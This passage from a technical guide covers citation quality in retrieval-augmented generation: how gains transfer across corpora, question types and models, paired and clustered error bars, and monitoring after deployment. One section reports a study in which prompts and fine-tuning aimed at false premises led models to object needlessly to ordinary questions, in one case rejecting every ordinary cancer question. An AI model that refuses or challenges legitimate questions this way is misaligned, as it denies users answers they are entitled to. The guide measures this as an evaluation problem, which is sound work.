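Fine-tuning and test-time methods can be combined. AGREE puts a tuned model inside a search loop, and most of its gain in citation recall came from the tuning. FineRef trains the model to revise its answers. On ASQA, this correction step raised citation F1 from 77.4 to 84.7 and correctness from 38.6% to 43.1%, but the model has to write the answer twice.

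Retrieval also improves a tuned model's results. In *What Should I Cite?* (2026), a tuned 30-billion-parameter model that recommends academic papers scored 0.165 on one task without retrieval and 0.303 with it.

A team that can't train its main model can train a small helper instead. *ATTRICITE* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to find the paper that a passage of academic writing should cite. It has five actions for searching and reading, and must choose a paper it retrieved, so it can't invent one. The helper in *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) writes clarifying questions for the user.

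The entailment models used to check claims are also fine-tuned beforehand. Qian and colleagues compared three checkers for VeriCite on 200 ASQA questions, with Llama3-8B-Instruct writing the answers. Citation F1 was 73.0 when Llama3-8B-Instruct checked its own claims, 80.1 with the entailment model TRUE, and 79.2 with the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek-R1 result suggests that VeriCite's gains don't depend on using TRUE for both checking and scoring.

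A helper like this can stay in place when the provider retires the main model. The team has to audit the helper again, though, because it was trained to catch the old model's mistakes and the new model may make different ones.

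## Testing whether a gain carries over to other documents and questions

An improvement measured on one set of questions may shrink, disappear or turn into a loss when a team adds documents, users ask different things or a provider replaces the model. Teams often miss this with an ordinary test set because its questions resemble the ones they used for tuning.

### Four changes that can break a gain

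A gain may not carry over to new documents because a method often adapts to one corpus. A method adapted to short passages that state each fact outright, for example, may do little for manuals or tables. AGREE's search loop barely improved citations on a company's own documents, and TTARAG's weight updates helped far more with biomedical questions than with mixed web questions. The new documents may also lack the evidence needed to answer the questions. *MRAG* (2026), a biomedical benchmark, reports a PubMedQA score of 68.5 with a medical search corpus and 57.4 with a general one.

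New question types need a different form of answer. FullCite's matched quotations put citations on far more yes/no answers but made those answers less accurate. Similarly, a prompt that requires one cited fact per sentence suits "when" questions but may make it harder to compare two rules.

Changing the retriever changes which passages reach the prompt and their order. *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several retrievers on NQ. The best one led the model to the right answer on 43% of questions, but for 77% of questions, at least one of the retrievers did. Two retrievers with the same average can therefore fail on different questions, and a prompt tuned around one retriever's failures may not suit the other. Better retrieval usually helps, and *One Size Does Not Fit All!* (2026) found that answers on HotpotQA and MuSiQue improved steadily with retrieval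 quality. But the 2025 comparison found no such pattern outside question answering, so a retrieval score can't replace testing the answers.

A new model version can make a correction obsolete. Optimizers write prompts to correct one model's mistakes, and a newer model may not make those mistakes or may follow the corrections too literally. A team also has to rebuild any steering directions and cartridges for the new version.

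### A grid of documents and questions

A transfer test can use a grid with one row for each corpus and one column for each question type:

1. Collect questions for every cell of the grid, and keep questions about the same document together so that none appear in both tuning and testing.
2. Tune the system in one cell, holding back some of that cell's questions.
3. Freeze the prompt, model version, retriever, number of passages, thresholds, budget and judge.
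4. Run the adapted and unadapted systems on the same held-back questions in every cell.
5. Report the change in each cell, including refusals and the numbers of questions fixed and broken.

To test a new retriever or model, the team repeats the grid with only that part changed. If both changed at once, the team could not tell which one caused a loss.

In this invented example, each cell covers 100 questions and shows how many answers were correct and fully supported before and after adaptation. The team tuned its prompt on single facts from the handbook.

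| Documents | Single facts | Yes/no questions | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | 62 → 76 | 60 → 63 | 50 → 55 |
| IT manuals | 58 → 66 | 61 → 49 | 47 → 53 |

The average score rises by 4 points, or by 2 if the team leaves out the cell it tuned on, but the score on yes/no questions about the manuals falls by 12. Perhaps the new prompt includes an instruction to decline unless a passage states the answer outright, and manuals rarely contain a plain "yes" or "no". If half of all users ask yes/no questions about the manuals and the rest are spread evenly over the other cells, the new prompt lowers the overall score by 2.4 points.

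### Working out whether a difference is real

Both systems answer the same questions, so the team should compare them question by question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas. For each question *i*, let *d*ᵢ be the adapted system's score minus the unadapted system's score. Then:

standard error = √(variance of *d* / number of questions)

95% interval = average of *d* ± 1.96 × standard error

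Suppose that in the cell that got worse, the new prompt fixed 5 answers, broke 17 and left 78 unchanged. The average of *d* is −0.12, its variance is 0.208 and the standard error is 0.046. The interval runs from −21 to −3 points, so the loss is unlikely to be chance. If the team treated 61% and 49% as results from two separate sets of questions, the interval would run from −26 to +2 points, and they might dismiss the loss as noise.

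Counting fixed and broken answers can reveal changes that are not visible in the overall score. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) optimized a prompt for GPT-4o-mini on questions about hearsay law. On 49 test questions, the new prompt fixed eight answers and broke nine, so the score fell by only one answer.

Claims need more care than questions because several claims from one answer aren't independent observations. If the search misses the page on laptop loans, every sentence about laptop loans may fail together. Suppose 40 answers contain five claims each, and the claims in an answer always succeed or fail together. The 200 claims then hold only as much information as 40, and the usual formula makes the standard error too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The clustered version first adds up the deviations within each answer:

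standard error = (1 / number of claims) × √( Σ over answers of (Σ over the answer's claims of (*d* − average *d*))² )

Miller found that accounting for clustering made standard errors on real test results 1.1 to 3 times as large. The simplest remedy is to average the claim scores in each answer and treat each question as one observation. If several questions depend on one document, the document should be the cluster.

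Tests on small cells can miss real losses. With the variance in this example, 100 questions are nearly enough to detect a 12-point change four times out of five, but detecting a 5-point change that often would take about 650. Testing many cells also produces false alarms. If nothing had changed, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have a 26% chance of flagging at least one cell. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that handles paired tests, clusters, sample sizes and the correction for multiple comparisons.

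### How much of a tuning gain survives

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to improve an agent's citations. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 rewrote its prompts. A wrong answer scored 0. A correct answer scored up to 1, depending on whether the links worked, whether the sources were relevant and supported the claims, and whether the citations were numbered properly. They used 24 tasks for training, 24 for choosing the best prompt and 500 for the final test, and no topic appeared in more than one set.

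The best prompt gained 0.202 on the tasks used to choose it but only 0.079 on the final test, where the score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. It improved the results on 287 of the 500 test tasks and made 147 worse. The 95% interval for the gain, 0.051 to 0.107, was calculated as if the tasks were independent, but they came from 254 topics. Because there were only about two tasks per topic, accounting for the clustering would probably widen the interval somewhat without bringing it down to zero. Two more runs of the optimizer produced gains of 0.130 and 0.112 on the final test.

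Lumer and colleagues conclude that the gap came mostly from picking the best of seven prompts on only 24 tasks with a noisy judge, because the top score in such a selection is partly luck. Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of training questions with their answers, but these seem to have had little effect, since the prompt gained only 0.090 on the 24 training questions themselves.

The rules that carried over were general, such as putting the answer first, giving each claim its own citation and checking that the page supports the claim. The optimizer's prompts gained 0.075 on new topics when it received a separate comment on each aspect of the citations, but lost 0.021 when it received only an overall score. Each figure averages only two runs. All the topics came from one collection, and the agent and search tool stayed the same, so this experiment tested new topics but not a new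 retriever or model.

### When challenging false premises spoils ordinary answers

A method that improves answers to one type of question can also make answers to another type much worse. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (August 2026), Wang, Shwartz and Gonen studied questions with false premises, such as "In which year did Anne Frank give birth to Goethe?" A good system should correct the false premise, but answer ordinary questions without inventing objections.

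They used four datasets, each with both kinds of question:

- **Cancer-Myth** has questions about cancer, which a model wrote from common myths and physicians checked.
- **(QA)²** has real search queries.
- **Syn-QA²** has artificial questions made by swapping names in a database of facts.
- **CREPE** has questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

The researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash and four open models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B. They tried plain prompts, prompts that warn of false premises, systems that extract and check each premise, GEPA, and LoRA fine-tuning. In almost every setting, methods that caught more false premises also challenged ordinary questions more often.

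GEPA tuned the prompt using up to 500 scoring calls, with only false-premise questions in one version and both false-premise and ordinary questions in the other. The table shows the percentage of Gemini 3 Flash's answers that got the top score of 5 when the prompt included all the available passages. A 5 means the answer fully corrected the premise of a false-premise question or raised no needless objection to an ordinary one.

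| Dataset and question type | Plain prompt | GEPA, false premises only | GEPA, both types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth, false premise | 40 | 96 | 63 |
| Cancer-Myth, ordinary | 99 | 22 | 93 |
| CREPE, false premise | 49 | 77 | 76 |
| CREPE, ordinary | 99 | 72 | 87 |
| (QA)², false premise | 85 | 85 | 83 |
| (QA)², ordinary | 99 | 99 | 100 |

Including ordinary questions in the tuning prevented most of the damage on Cancer-Myth, about half on CREPE and less on Syn-QA². On Syn-QA² without passages, Gemini wrongly rejected 8% of ordinary questions with the plain prompt, 34% after tuning on false premises and 28% after tuning on both types of question. The tradeoff was worse for the smaller Gemma model. On CREPE without passages, tuning on false premises raised its top scores on false-premise questions from 42% to 49% but lowered its top scores on ordinary questions from 97% to 47%.

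LoRA fine-tuning had the most extreme result. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for three passes over the data, separately for Cancer-Myth and CREPE, because the other two datasets were too small. Without passages, the model trained on Cancer-Myth fully corrected 62% of that dataset's false premises, up from 1%, but it rejected every ordinary cancer question. Cancer-Myth had no reference answers for its ordinary questions, so the ordinary training examples came from a set of science questions. The model may therefore have learned that any question about cancer contains a mistake. CREPE supplied training examples of both types, and the model trained on it answered 92% of ordinary questions normally, down from 97%. But the share of false premises on which it earned the top score also fell, from 20% to 13%.

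Wang and colleagues trace the problem to weak fact-checking. When they gave Gemini the premises of the Cancer-Myth questions with all the passages, it correctly rejected 98% of the false premises but accepted only 25% of the true ones. Its instructions allowed only "true" or "false", so it could not report that evidence was missing. A grounded system should distinguish false claims from claims that the passages do not mention.

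The best method overall depends on how common false premises are. The researchers labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found false premises in about 13%. At that rate, the plain prompt did best. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%, and the researchers expect higher rates in fields such as medicine. For the Cancer-Myth scores in the table, the prompt tuned on both types would do best if more than about 21% of questions had false premises. This assumes that both kinds of error do equal harm, which a medical service might well dispute.

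The scores have two limits. Gemini 3 Flash both judged the answers and guided GEPA, though its ratings agreed well with those of three graduate students on the datasets other than Cancer-Myth. The model being tested also gets full marks on an ordinary question if it answers without objecting, even if its answer is wrong, so the study measures needless challenges rather than general accuracy.

### Moving a prompt to another model or dataset

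Optimized prompts often carry over to another model, but the gain is usually smaller. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA's prompts for Qwen3-8B on GPT-4.1 mini and raised its average on six tasks by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 mini itself. The moved prompt helped almost as much as the tuned one on HotpotQA, but on one of the maths tasks it added only about 1 point, compared with 6 for the tuned prompt. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), most prompts moved from DeepSeek-V3 to Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 also helped, but by less, and a few did worse than the original prompt. In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026), prompts for questions about images also worked on another model, but the prompt tuned on that model worked best.

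Other experiments found little or no benefit from moving prompts between models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that doing so lowered accuracy on a test of logical inference by an average of 1.4%. In *APO-DD* (2026), some prompts that helped Qwen3.5-9B separate overlapping conversations made Gemma-4-12B do worse than it did with the starting prompt.

The largest comparison, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026), tested the best prompt from each of seven models on the others, using chess puzzles. Of the 49 pairings, 31 improved, 16 got worse and 2 did not change. A large gain on one model was a poor predictor of whether a prompt would help others. The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had the largest gain on its own model but harmed five of the seven others. The prompt for Jev 1.13, which picks from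 a list of moves instead of writing text, improved all seven. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, a larger gain than any prompt tuned on DeepSeek itself produced.

The chess study also had the models use their puzzle prompts to play from ordinary opening positions, but the quality of their moves did not improve significantly. *TextReg* (2026) similarly found that prompts from existing optimizers often scored lower on new datasets than a plain request to reason step by step. Its own method, which discourages overly specific prompts, usually did better. On harder versions of an object-tracking task, it beat one of those optimizers by about 10 points with Llama-3.1-8B.

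Worked examples can be just as specific to one model. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes cutting examples down to the shortest text that still worked. The version shortened for Gemma-2-9B worked on all five other models, while the version shortened for Qwen2.5-32B worked on none of the others.

Search settings may carry over more easily when they don't depend on the model. The system in *SAGE* (2026) used NQ questions and Llama-3.1-8B to learn how much to retrieve, relying only on signals from the search. The same settings worked on two other datasets and three other models. They met service targets 46 to 52 percentage points more often than always fetching ten passages, with no loss of accuracy. A detector of unsupported answers may need retraining, however. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that its detector worked better on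 new datasets when the training data was more varied.

None of these experiments on moving prompts between models scored citations, so a team still has to measure them after a move.

### Missing answers, conflicting documents and other languages

The grid should have a column for questions that the documents can't answer. A simple way to build it is to remove the supporting passages for answerable questions, so that each question appears both with and without its evidence. The fine-tuned models from Mishra and colleagues were good at refusing such questions, but the test resembled their training, so the models might still fail to notice when a company handbook lacks the answer.

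Conflicting documents, such as last year's policy and this year's, also need their own column. The team has to decide in advance whether a good answer gives only the current rule or also mentions the old one. A gain on consistent documents is weak evidence of a gain on conflicting ones, since even the method that Li and colleagues designed for such conflicts got most questions about invented company facts wrong.

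There is little evidence on languages other than English. ALCE's questions are in English, and Wang and colleagues discarded other languages when they estimated how common false premises are. CaLM and Accept or Repair are likely to fail across languages because both compare words, and an English answer from a German handbook shares few words with its source. A team can translate part of its question set and add a row for each language. All translations of a question belong in one cluster. Miller found that clustering nearly doubled the standard error on a set of maths problems in many languages.

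### Checks after deployment

| Change | What to run | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| New or edited documents | The fixed questions, plus new ones about the changed pages | Outdated facts from prompts, notes, caches or trained weights |
| New retriever or index | A count of questions whose passages contain the answer, then the full grid | Questions that now fail, even if the average holds |
| New model version | The adapted and unadapted systems on both versions | Whether the adaptation still helps |
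| No known change | A small fixed set every week, and a sample of recent questions | Drift in a hosted model, or new types of question |

A new model needs all four runs because the adapted system's score can rise with a better model even when the adaptation does harm. Suppose adaptation raised the old model's score from 60% to 72%, and the new model scores 80% with the plain prompt and 77% with the adaptation. The adapted system has improved by 5 points, but the adaptation now lowers the new model's score by 3 points, so the team should remove it.

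Updates can also make some answers worse while the average improves. Mitra and Mahmud cite an earlier study of hosted models that detect abusive text, in which 10.9% of predictions got worse after updates. Even when overall accuracy rose, some predictions that had been correct usually became wrong.

To tell such changes from ordinary variation, the team can run the old version twice and compare the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of check and sets limits in advance on how much change is acceptable. For example, a team might accept a new version only if the whole 95% interval lies above −3 points. An interval of −2 to +4 would pass, but one of −6 to +5 would fail, even though it includes zero, because the test was too small to rule out a loss of more than 3 points. The team would then need more questions, and should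 run them before the provider shuts the old version down.
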